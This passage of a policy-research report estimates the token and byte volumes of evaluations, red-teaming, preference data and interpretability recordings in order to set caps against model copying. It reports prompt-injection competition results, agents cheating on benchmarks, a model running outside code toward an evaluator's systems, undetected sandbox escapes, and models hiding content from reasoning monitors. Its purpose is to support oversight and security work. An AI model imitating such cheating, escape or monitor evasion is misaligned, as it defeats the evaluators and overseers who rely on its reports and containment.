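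- 78 × 10 × 2.5 million = 1.95 billion tokens, of which about 19 million written
- 78 × 10 × 50 million = 39 billion tokens, of which about 380 million written

Both figures for written output assume the share from the Fable 5.2 run. The second may be too high, because longer rollouts involve proportionally more reading and many rollouts would finish before using up the allowance. Still, changing one setting could raise the output of the same 78 tasks up to twentyfold.

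### Red-teaming volumes

Red-teamers try many times because most attempts fail. The largest public count comes from a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held in March and April 2025 with AISI among the sponsors. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules through prompt injection, the planting of instructions for an agent in a message or other material it will read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded.

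This comes to about 82,000 attempts per model and 900 per person. At 300 tokens per reply, each model would have written about 25 million tokens, and at 3,000 tokens about 246 million. The higher figure is plausible for agents that take several steps or reason before they act.

Red-team counts can also leave out much of the output. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a second competition, which covered 13 models and 37 kinds of misbehavior. Its organizers recorded an attempt whenever a participant tried an attack on a model, but a submission only when the participant asked for a judgment. Participants could make several attempts before submitting one, so the number of submissions understates how often the models replied. The organizers also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, which probably made the replies shorter and less useful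 to someone trying to copy a model.

Automated red-teaming can produce less or more output than this. Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the attacks from its first competition and tested them on 19 models. Running that set once on one model would produce 1.4 million tokens at 300 tokens per reply. The output of an automated search is harder to predict, because a program writes new attacks in response to earlier replies and continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit. With 500 goals, 100 attempts per goal, two settings and 3,000 tokens per reply, it would produce 300 million tokens.

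In an automated audit, another AI model holds long conversations with the model under test and looks for misconduct. Firm counts are hard to find for automated searches and for the audits of 2026, so their output has to be estimated with the formula. If the auditor runs 100 scenarios once each, with 30 replies of 500 tokens per conversation, the model under test writes 1.5 million tokens. If it runs 500 scenarios ten times each in each of two settings, with 30 replies of 2,000 tokens per conversation, the total is 600 million. Only the tested model's replies count here, unless the auditor is also a closed model whose developer wants to protect it.

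### What the outputs would teach a student

Evaluation and red-teaming outputs differ greatly in how much they would teach a student model. Refusals would teach it very little, because they are short and similar to one another, and almost any instruction-following model can already produce them. A million refusals might use up a large cap while giving little help to someone trying to copy the model.

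However, some failed attacks don't end in a refusal. When an attacker hides an instruction in a document, a good agent may ignore it and finish the user's task. The transcript then shows competent tool use that a student model could learn from. The 44 competition scenarios limited the variety of these examples, even across 82,000 attempts.

Successful attacks raise a different concern because they include text that the developer trained the model not to write. They averaged about 2,800 per model in the 2025 competition. Many would teach a student model nothing dangerous, since an agent needs no special skill to make a forbidden purchase in a simulated shop. But red-teamers who test for help with weapons or hacking may obtain detailed instructions. Khilar's results suggest that about a hundred good examples can bring out a skill that a student already has. A few hundred successes on a dangerous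 subject could therefore be a greater concern than all the failed attacks combined.

Solutions to hard tasks are the most useful outputs for copying an ability. The Artificial Analysis index has 1,016 distinct agent tasks, of which 198 involve software projects or general command-line work. The model will not solve all of them, and someone copying it would probably discard most of the failures. There are more factual questions (3,000), but a student model that learned the answers would gain facts rather than a method.

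The number of tasks run can understate how much an agent's transcripts contain. A 50-step rollout shows the model responding to 50 different situations, including errors and unexpected results. Someone trying to copy the model could use each step as a separate training example, although steps from one task overlap and probably teach less than the same number of steps from unrelated tasks.

### Why evaluators need reasoning traces

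An evaluator who sees only scores can mistake cheating for ability. When Kapoor and colleagues examined their transcripts, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the work. They also found that one scaffold had given the agents examples from the test, and they had to drop its results. Both problems had inflated the scores and were visible only in the transcripts.

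AISI has used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. In one case, a setup mistake made a task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

A model's actions don't always show what it is trying to do, but its reasoning trace can show whether it misunderstood an instruction, noticed that it was in a test or chose to break a rule. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors detected misbehavior better when they could read the trace, and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

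AISI's December 2026 report shows what can happen when a monitor can see a model's actions but not its reasoning traces. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the rollouts in which it tried, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models.

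AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64 percent of rollouts, so undetected escapes made up only about 16 percent of the total. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, a monitor that can miss almost half of the attempts is not enough for a safety evaluation, so the evaluator has good reason to ask for the trace.

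The same report gives a reason not to rely too heavily on traces. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had previously tested was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Wang, Low and colleagues expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as OpenAI's models grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

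A less reliable trace is still evidence, and evaluators can learn that traces are becoming less reliable only by comparing them with what models do. It therefore seems premature to conclude that evaluators will soon need traces less and that developers can keep them private.

Copiers want traces because a trace that shows an evaluator how the model reached a decision also shows a student model how to reach it. The student model in Jiang's study lost more than half its mathematics score when the teacher's answers came without worked steps. Longer traces make monitoring easier, but they also contain more text to train on. Removing traces would therefore protect the model but weaken the evaluation. The evaluator needs to read the traces, or have a trusted program read them, but may not need to take copies away.

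### What smaller samples cost

When a cap is too low for the planned evaluation, the evaluator can cut repeats, tasks, settings or the length of each rollout. Fewer rollouts make the result less precise. Statisticians express precision as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent rollouts, the interval extends on each side by about:

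- 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At a success rate of 50 percent, 100 rollouts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5, so halving the margin takes four times as much output.

In the robotics study, for example, Lai and colleagues gave three models a separately trained robot controller as an additional tool and compared success with and without it over 320 attempts per condition.

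| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.6% | 36.2% | +25.6 | +21.2 to +30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.8% | 39.4% | +5.6 | not significant |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 48.4% | −8.4 | −14.4 to −2.5 |

For Sonnet, 320 attempts were too few to tell whether the tool helped. Treating the attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points on the difference, which is larger than the difference. Around 570 attempts per condition would reduce the margin to 5.6 points. For Opus, the data were just enough to show that the tool did harm. With a quarter as many attempts, the interval would have been about twice as wide, from roughly −20 to +4, and the researchers could not have ruled out a benefit.

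Cutting tasks usually does more damage than cutting repeats. Repeats average out the luck in attempts at each task, but they can't show how the model would do on tasks outside the set. Suppose the average success rate is 50 percent, and differences in task difficulty account for 60 percent of the variation between rollouts, with luck accounting for the rest. Running 100 tasks five times each would give a margin of error of about 8 points for similar tasks. Running 500 tasks once each would take the same number of rollouts and give a margin of about 4 points.

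New tasks make an evaluation more precise, but they also weaken security by giving someone trying to copy the model more distinct prompts to learn from. Repeated tasks are less useful for both purposes. A limit on distinct prompts would therefore restrict the part of the evaluation that contributes most to its accuracy.

Measuring rare behavior takes the largest samples. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of rollouts, 50 rollouts have a 60 percent chance of missing it entirely, and 300 have a 5 percent chance. Red-teaming with only one attempt per behavior can likewise make models look far safer than they are. When Gray Swan tested its stored attacks, one attempt per behavior made models break their rules for 20 to 60 percent of behaviors. With ten attempts per behavior, the figure approached 100 percent for most models.

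Some planned rollouts are unnecessary, however. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, reports that optstop removed between 57 and 97 percent of the trials in a typical design with 200 items and ten repeats, which would leave between 60 and 860 of 2,000 rollouts. AISI found that stopping early did not affect the score estimates, and the tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. The tests used public benchmarks with many repeats, so an evaluator who had planned only two or three repeats would save less.

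Shortening the rollouts is worse than reducing their number, because it biases the result toward underestimating the model. An evaluator with few rollouts at least knows that the result is uncertain, but short rollouts can give a precise result that makes a dangerous model look safe. AISI estimated that the newest models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80 percent success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In one simulated network attack, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

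### Ranges for one project

The table applies the formula to one project on one model. The figures are for generated tokens, including any reasoning the researcher can't see.

| Project | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | 200 tasks × 1 × 1 × 600 = 120,000 | 1,000 tasks × 10 × 3 × 7,000 = 210 million |
| Agent evaluation | 50 tasks × 3 × 1 × 25,000 = 3.75 million | 100 tasks × 10 × 2 × 500,000 = 1 billion |
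| Broad index of nine evaluations | 73 million (median model) | 275 million (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Human red-teaming | 10 people × 900 attempts × 300 = 2.7 million | 82,000 attempts × 3,000 = 246 million |
| Automated attacks | 4,700 stored attacks × 300 = 1.4 million | 500 goals × 100 attempts × 2 × 3,000 = 300 million |
| Automated audit | 100 scenarios × 1 × 1 × 15,000 = 1.5 million | 500 scenarios × 10 × 2 × 60,000 = 600 million |

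Only the broad index row is based on measured output. The lengths for question-and-answer tests come from the reasoning traces in *Compress-Distill*. The lengths for agent evaluations are 1 percent of AISI's allowances of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The number of red-teaming attempts comes from the 2025 competition, but the reply lengths are assumptions, as are the sizes of the automated search and the audits.

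The high estimates are for thorough projects, but larger ones are possible. A few hundred rollouts on tasks that take a person a week could exceed a billion output tokens, if the model writes at least 1 percent of the tokens it processes. Early stopping could cut many of the high estimates by half or more, provided the evaluator does not use it to shorten individual rollouts.

Before settling on an allowance, the evaluator can run a small pilot inside the enclave to measure output per rollout. The pilot should include some of the hardest tasks, because a few very long rollouts can produce much of the total output. The allowance also needs a margin for failed connections and faulty setups. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call up to 30 times, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered the fault in their scaffold only after they had paid for the runs.

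## Counting the output of preference-data collection

Preference data consists of judgments, by people or AI models, about which answer to a prompt is better. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts the judge's choices and can score new answers. They then train a chat model to write answers that score well. Researchers use the same data to study what people and models prefer, such as long answers or heavy formatting.

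A closed model can write the answers for others to judge, or it can judge answers that others wrote. Its output is then one of the following:

- as writer: prompts × answers per prompt × share written by the closed model × tokens per answer
- as judge: answers judged × grades per answer × tokens per grade

A closed model produces 3 million tokens if it writes two 300-token answers to each of 5,000 prompts, but only 10,000 tokens if it instead gives each of those answers a one-token grade.

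### Sizes of published datasets

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a closed model, GPT-4, both to answer prompts and to judge answers. They collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The 255,864 answers averaged 305 tokens, for a total of about 78 million. On average, each model in the pool wrote about 15,000 answers, or 4.6 million tokens. GPT-4 then scored every answer on four qualities and wrote a critique averaging 143 tokens. The critiques total about 37 million tokens, so GPT-4 wrote roughly eight times as much judging answers as it did answering prompts.

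The dataset has more pairs (340,025) than answers, because four answers to one prompt can form up to six pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the number of tokens.

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects human judgments on a larger scale. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for neither. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses a log of 1.8 million of these votes, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses a later release of 135,634. *Search Arena* (2025) applied the same format to models that search the web. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes data from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government.

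The table estimates how much an average model wrote for each dataset. The estimates use the measured answer length for UltraFeedback and an assumed 300 to 3,000 tokens per answer for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Models | Answers per model | Output tokens per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts | 17 | 15,000 | 4.6 million |
| Arena log, 2023–24 | 1,799,991 votes | 129 | 28,000 | 8–84 million |
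| Arena release, 2025 | 135,634 votes | 53 | 5,100 | 1.5–15 million |
| Search Arena, 2025 | 24,000 conversations | 13 | 3,700 | 1.1–11 million |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | 641,277 turns | at least 119 | up to 10,800 | 3–32 million |

The Arena figures count one answer from each model per vote, although some conversations include more. Many users also leave without voting. Search Arena collected 12,000 votes from its 24,000 conversations, and Compar:IA collected about 208,000 reactions from its 641,277 turns. Someone who based a limit on the expected number of votes could underestimate the output by a factor of two or three.

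Agents produce far more text per judgment. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 pairs of websites that AI agents had built for Arena users, with a record of each agent's work. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents averaged about 17,000 output tokens per attempt at investment-banking tasks. If each website took that many tokens, the pairs would total about 233 million tokens, three times as many as UltraFeedback's answers, from one-fiftieth as many pairs.

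The largest sets combine many earlier projects. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. At 305 tokens per answer, the original 40 million pairs could hold up to 24 billion tokens. This total is a poor guide to what one project needs from one model, because the answers came from many models over several years.

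### Why content cannot separate research from copying

Preference researchers collect prompts, answers and judgments that together form complete training examples, whereas evaluators mainly produce scores, with transcripts as evidence. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained student models on such preference records in two standard ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the preferred answer, while direct preference optimization trains it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Someone copying a model could use either method on a research dataset without changing the file.

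Cui and colleagues worked openly and for a research purpose, but they used much the same procedure as someone copying a model. They collected answers and scores from closed models, trained a reward model on them, and used it to improve an open chat model. A reviewer could not reliably tell such a project from a competitor's by inspecting the data, because the difference lies in who has permission and how they later use the data. This makes preference data the hardest kind of research output to limit.

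Some preference research needs only the votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tests a theory of how people choose among options, mainly using the log of 1.8 million votes. It needed the answers only to measure how similar two models were in wording, meaning and style, and took them from two smaller releases. *What Wins a Vote?* needed the text of the answers to relate votes to formatting, length and vocabulary, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) needed it to measure features of the answers in about 128,000 English comparisons.

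A general preference dataset is probably a weak source for copying a specialized skill. The 2025 Arena release spans 126 languages and many kinds of task, and averages only about 5,100 answers per model. In Khilar's simulation, the chatbot prompts available to the copier included fewer than 3,000 mathematics questions. The danger is greater when researchers choose the prompts themselves. For example, a study of which hacking advice experts prefer could supply several thousand good examples of one skill, already sorted by quality.

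### How a grade trains a student

A copier can use a closed model as a judge, having the student model write the answers and the closed model grade them, so the closed model's own answers aren't needed. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train models in medicine and science, where many questions have no single correct answer.

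A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem:

- advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a closed model grades eight attempts by a student model, giving two of them a 1 and the other six a 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each good attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. Training makes the text of the good attempts more likely and that of the bad ones less likely. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, the closed model's eight one-token grades guide training on 8,000 tokens generated by the student.

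Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic did not say how many of the campaign's 150,000 exchanges were for grading, but a full training run may need fewer than 150,000 grades.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested how much a student model can learn from grades alone. The closed model GPT-5.2-chat gave a single overall score to each answer from Qwen3-4B, a student with about 4 billion parameters. The mathematics training ran for at most 531 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, so the teacher gave at most about 136,000 grades. Even at four tokens per grade, that is only about 540,000 tokens. They also tested a fuller method, in which the teacher wrote four answers to each problem and used them to draw up a rubric.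 The table gives the percentage scores.

| Test | Student before training | Grades only | Fuller method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 24.2 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2024, student reasons at length first | 70.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 35.7 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 78.7 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 92.8 |

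In the first row, grades alone achieved almost all the gain of a method that also required about 68,000 full answers from the teacher, which would total 170 million tokens at 2,500 tokens each. This is less alarming than it seems, because the second row shows that the student could already solve most of these problems when it reasoned at length. The grades mainly elicited that ability in its ordinary mode. A copier could also have graded contest mathematics with an answer key and no closed model.

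On the science test, grades made almost no difference, although the student started 43 points behind the teacher. This is expected, because grades can only favor the better of the student's own attempts. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the student learns nothing from them. Grades are therefore a greater concern for skills the student already has but doesn't reliably use than for skills it lacks, although this evidence comes from one small student model.

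Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a weaker result in *Autorubric*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student to follow complex instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The student's score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at its best checkpoint, but a check with a second judge was inconclusive. The judge gave about 95,000 verdicts on 12,800 answers, for about $12. About 320 prompts were enough for the whole run because the student answered each one repeatedly, so a limit on distinct prompts would not stop this kind of copying either.

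Grades can also pass on traits unrelated to the quality of an answer. Magistrali and colleagues had a student model write lists of numbers and had a judge model, instructed to love a particular animal, choose between them. After training on up to 30,000 of these choices, the student's preference shifted toward that animal. Each choice is one bit, so 30,000 of them fit in 4 kilobytes. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar but small effect from scores alone in 17 of 46 usable settings. They did not detect it when the judge came from a different model family, so a competitor's student would probably not pick up a closed model's hidden traits this way.

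A copier can use saved grades to train a student, and also to train a reward model that can grade any number of new answers without the closed model. Cui and colleagues' reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, agreed with human choices 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such a model is only a rough substitute for a person, but no cap applies to it once the grades have left the enclave. Training the reward model inside the enclave would avoid exporting the grades.

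Copiers can also use other judges. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with an open judge of 1.7 billion parameters raised a student model's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. But some open models judge poorly. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels about 60 percent of the time and the open Llama-3.1-8B only 19 percent. A closed model's grades are most valuable on subjects that open judges handle badly.

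### What grading costs

Grading work can cost more than generating it. Dücker and colleagues paid $14.36 for agents to make 24 attempts at banking tasks. The agents read 35.6 million tokens and wrote 405,000. AI graders then decided whether the work met 2,464 criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, one round of grading cost between $9.81 and $80.92 depending on the software, or 0.7 to 5.6 times as much as the attempts. The comparison is rough because different models did the work and the grading.

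The most expensive software sent the agent's full record to the model again for every criterion, while the cheapest had the grader open the files once and judge many criteria together. Both produced final verdicts totaling 2,464 bits, or about 300 bytes.

Grading short answers is far cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about a hundredth of a cent per grade, while Dücker and colleagues paid 0.4 to 3.3 cents, mainly because their graders had much more to read. A researcher's bill is therefore a poor guide to how many grades they collected.

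### A comparison of 100,000 pairs and 100,000 grades

Suppose one researcher collects 100,000 pairs of answers from a closed model, and the answers' average length matches UltraFeedback's. Another has the same model grade 100,000 answers from an open student model on a scale of 0 to 9, with one token per grade.

- Pairs: 100,000 × 2 × 305 = 61 million tokens, or about 244 megabytes
- Grades: 100,000 × 1 = 100,000 tokens, or about 42 kilobytes when packed efficiently

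The pairs contain 610 times as many tokens as the grades, but they are less than 610 times as useful to someone copying the model. The grades would cover nearly three-quarters of the mathematics training in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

A cap of 10 million tokens, the earlier estimate for copying a narrow skill that the student model lacks, would stop the first researcher after about 16,400 pairs. The second could collect 10 million grades, enough for more than 70 such training runs. A cap of 100,000 tokens would still allow all the grades in the example, but only 164 pairs.

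The result depends partly on whether the operator counts all generated tokens or only exported ones. If the judge reasons for 500 tokens before each grade, it generates about 50 million tokens, nearly as many as the pairs contain, and a limit on exports would not include them. Counting the reasoning would not solve the problem, because a copier can ask for only a grade, while a researcher who wants to know why the judge chose one answer needs the explanation.

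### Ranges for one project

The table gives output tokens from one closed model, without any hidden reasoning.

| Project | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People compare the model with many others | 3,700 answers × 300 = 1.1 million | 28,000 answers × 3,000 = 84 million |
| The model writes every answer | 1,000 prompts × 2 × 300 = 600,000 | 64,000 prompts × 4 × 2,500 = 640 million |
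| The model writes both attempts at agent tasks | 500 pairs × 2 × 17,000 = 17 million | 6,858 pairs × 2 × 17,000 = 233 million |
| The model gives bare grades | 1,000 answers × 1 × 1 = 1,000 | 256,000 answers × 4 × 1 = 1 million |
| The model writes critiques | 1,000 answers × 1 × 50 = 50,000 | 256,000 answers × 1 × 143 = 37 million |

The high estimates use the sizes of published datasets, while most of the low ones assume a small pilot study. Output length is the least certain input, especially for a model that writes long answers. For bare grades, even the high estimate fits under a cap of a few million tokens, yet it would supply more than seven training runs the size of Hong and colleagues' experiment, so an operator who wants to limit that use has to count grades rather than tokens.

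## Counting the output of interpretability work

Interpretability researchers mostly collect numbers from inside a model, and these take up far more space than text. The 100,000 pairs of answers in the preference example take up about 244 megabytes. Recording one layer of a large model while it processes a billion tokens produces about 20 terabytes, roughly 80,000 times as much. The model need not generate any text during the recording, so the output token count could be zero.

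### What researchers record and build

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. Researchers record these activations, next-token probabilities, and gradients, which measure how much a result would change if each activation or weight changed slightly.

Researchers build tools from these recordings. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to estimate whether the model is representing a particular thing, such as a false statement. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many features match ideas a person can recognize. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, examines a model that drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The developers found a strongly active Chinese-language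 feature, and when they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to predict a particular token in a particular prompt. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can build one with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate the computation inside a layer.

Honest researchers often need recordings from many parts of a model. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) studied "lens" methods, which translate activations from the middle of a model into next-token predictions. It found that a behavior can be most visible in one part of a model while changing the activations has the most effect in another. A researcher who could record only one layer might miss the more useful place to intervene.

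### The size of activations

The number of activations a layer produces for each token is the model's width. The size of a recording is then:

- bytes = width × bytes per number × layers × tokens

For a model with a width of 10,000, storing each number in two bytes:

- One token, one layer: 10,000 × 2 = 20 kilobytes
- One billion tokens, one layer: 20 terabytes
- One billion tokens, 100 layers: 2 petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes

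At one layer, a token's activations take about 5,000 times as much space as its four bytes of text. A 10-gigabyte export limit would allow 2.5 billion tokens of text, but one layer's activations for only 500,000 tokens.

A width of 10,000 is realistic for a large model. The table again uses two bytes per number, with dimensions from *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can run, and from the model card for *Kimi K3*.

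| Model | Width | Layers | One token, one layer | One token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 16 KB | 1.3 MB |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 33 KB | 4.1 MB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 14 KB | 0.9 MB |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 93 | 14 KB | 1.3 MB |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3 405B, but is less than half as wide. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the size of a recording, so whoever sets a limit should use the model's width instead.

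### Checking the formula against real projects

The best-documented large recording comes from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*. They trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models and published them. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described a recording from a much larger model. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* covers one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

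| Recording | Width | Tokens | Bytes per number | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one site | 3,584 | 8 billion | 4 | 115 TB | about 110 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 7,168 | 3 billion | 2 (assumed) | 43 TB | about 33 TB, compressed |

The formula is close in the first case. In the second, the difference is probably due to compression, which would have saved only about a quarter of the space. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes per number instead of two, which doubled their storage, so an operator needs to know the precision as well as the number of tokens.

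The project also recorded three sites in each layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the step after it, and the running total that passes to the next layer. So "layers" in the formula should be the number of recording sites. Recording 8 billion tokens at every site in the 2B and 9B models took about 19 petabytes. The whole project saved about 22 petabytes, including longer runs and some layers of a 27B model.

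Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) was about five times as large as its predecessor. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data for the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Together, these models produce about 650,000 activations per token, counting one site per layer. If most of the data was activations from three sites per layer at four bytes each, 110 petabytes would cover about 14 billion tokens. This estimate is plausible, since the SAEs in the first project each used 4 to 16 billion tokens.

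### Why a count of written tokens misses the activity

Researchers can run existing text through a model and record its activations without generating new text. Lieberum and colleagues did this with text similar to the training data of an earlier Gemma model, and many academic projects use public web pages.

Goodfire only had the model read existing text, which is faster than generating it because a model can process all the tokens of an existing document together but must write new tokens one at a time. A machine with eight processors read 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish the 3 billion tokens in about six hours. A rate limit of one million tokens a day would stretch the job to more than eight years if it applied to tokens read, but would not restrict it if it applied only to tokens written.

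Some interpretability projects do need the model to generate text. To study chat models, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models answer them. One dataset contains a million conversations, so writing one 300-token answer for each would produce 300 million tokens, about as much as Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for the index of nine evaluations. Researchers can also save such answers and feed them back to the model later, so an operator who counts only what the model writes during the recording would miss them.

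Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, also generate text. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a baseline that, after a warm start, trained for 500 rounds of 256 activations each. Those 128,000 activations would fill only about 1 gigabyte. But the first model writes eight descriptions of each activation, or about a million in total. At an assumed 100 tokens each, they would come to about 100 million tokens.

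### How much text an SAE needs

SAEs account for most of the storage in interpretability work, and recent experiments suggest that many projects record more than they need. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on a fixed total of 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B, but varied how many were distinct. They could save a smaller set and reuse it instead of recording fresh activations throughout.

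Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE can reproduce. Depending on the size of the dictionary, 20 to 160 million distinct activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the activations needed. At two bytes per number, the recordings shrink from about 10.5 terabytes to between 0.16 and 1.3 terabytes.

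Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse at reconstruction. But in one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million.

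The number of tokens a researcher needs therefore depends on the claim they want to make. Five million tokens may be enough to test a new kind of SAE, but they are weak support for a claim that a particular feature detects deception. More data would not fully solve this problem, because earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features.

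Safety researchers have a further reason to want large recordings, because dangerous behavior may be rare in ordinary text. Koriagin and colleagues give the probability that a feature is absent from a recording:

- probability of missing the feature = (1 − *p*)^*U*

Here *p* is the chance that a token activates the feature, and *U* is the number of distinct tokens. A feature that activates on one in 10 million tokens has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 5 million tokens, but less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from 50 million. These figures are approximate because tokens in the same document are related. A researcher who knows which behavior to look for can choose text that contains it and record far less data.

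Neither experiment used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. That reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't establish how many of those tokens must be distinct. An operator could reasonably ask a researcher to try a few hundred million first.

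Saving money is also an ordinary reason for researchers to keep recorded activations for a while. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. If researchers know all the training settings in advance, it can work better to generate activations during training and then discard them, as Ghosh and colleagues did. Even a project that processes billions of tokens may therefore never need a complete recording.

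### What internal signals add for a copier

Someone copying a model from its ordinary output sees which token the model chose at each step. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, like Kimi K3's, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. The original form of distillation used the full list of probabilities, which also covers the other 159,999 tokens. With access to activations, the person can also train the copy's layers to imitate the original's.

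Distillation can use existing text. If a researcher runs a billion tokens of public text through a model and saves the probabilities, each token gives a student model a prediction to match, even though the original model has written nothing. Ordinary web pages would mainly teach the student to predict web pages, so someone trying to copy a skill would choose text that demonstrates it, such as worked solutions to hard problems.

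With a 160,000-token vocabulary and two bytes per probability, a full list of next-token probabilities takes 320 kilobytes for each token of text, or 320 terabytes for a billion tokens. Saving only the 20 most likely next tokens and their probabilities would take roughly 120 bytes per token of text and keep much of the useful information. A byte limit that seems to rule out copying probabilities may therefore still let a copier take the most valuable ones.

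Activations are also less informative than their size suggests. In experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, the largest SAE represented each token with an average of 32 features from a dictionary of about 128,000, and reproduced 72 percent of the variation. Listing 32 features and their strengths takes about 130 bytes, while the original activations take 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number. A copier could use an SAE to fit about 60 times as many tokens under the same byte limit, but would lose the remaining detail.

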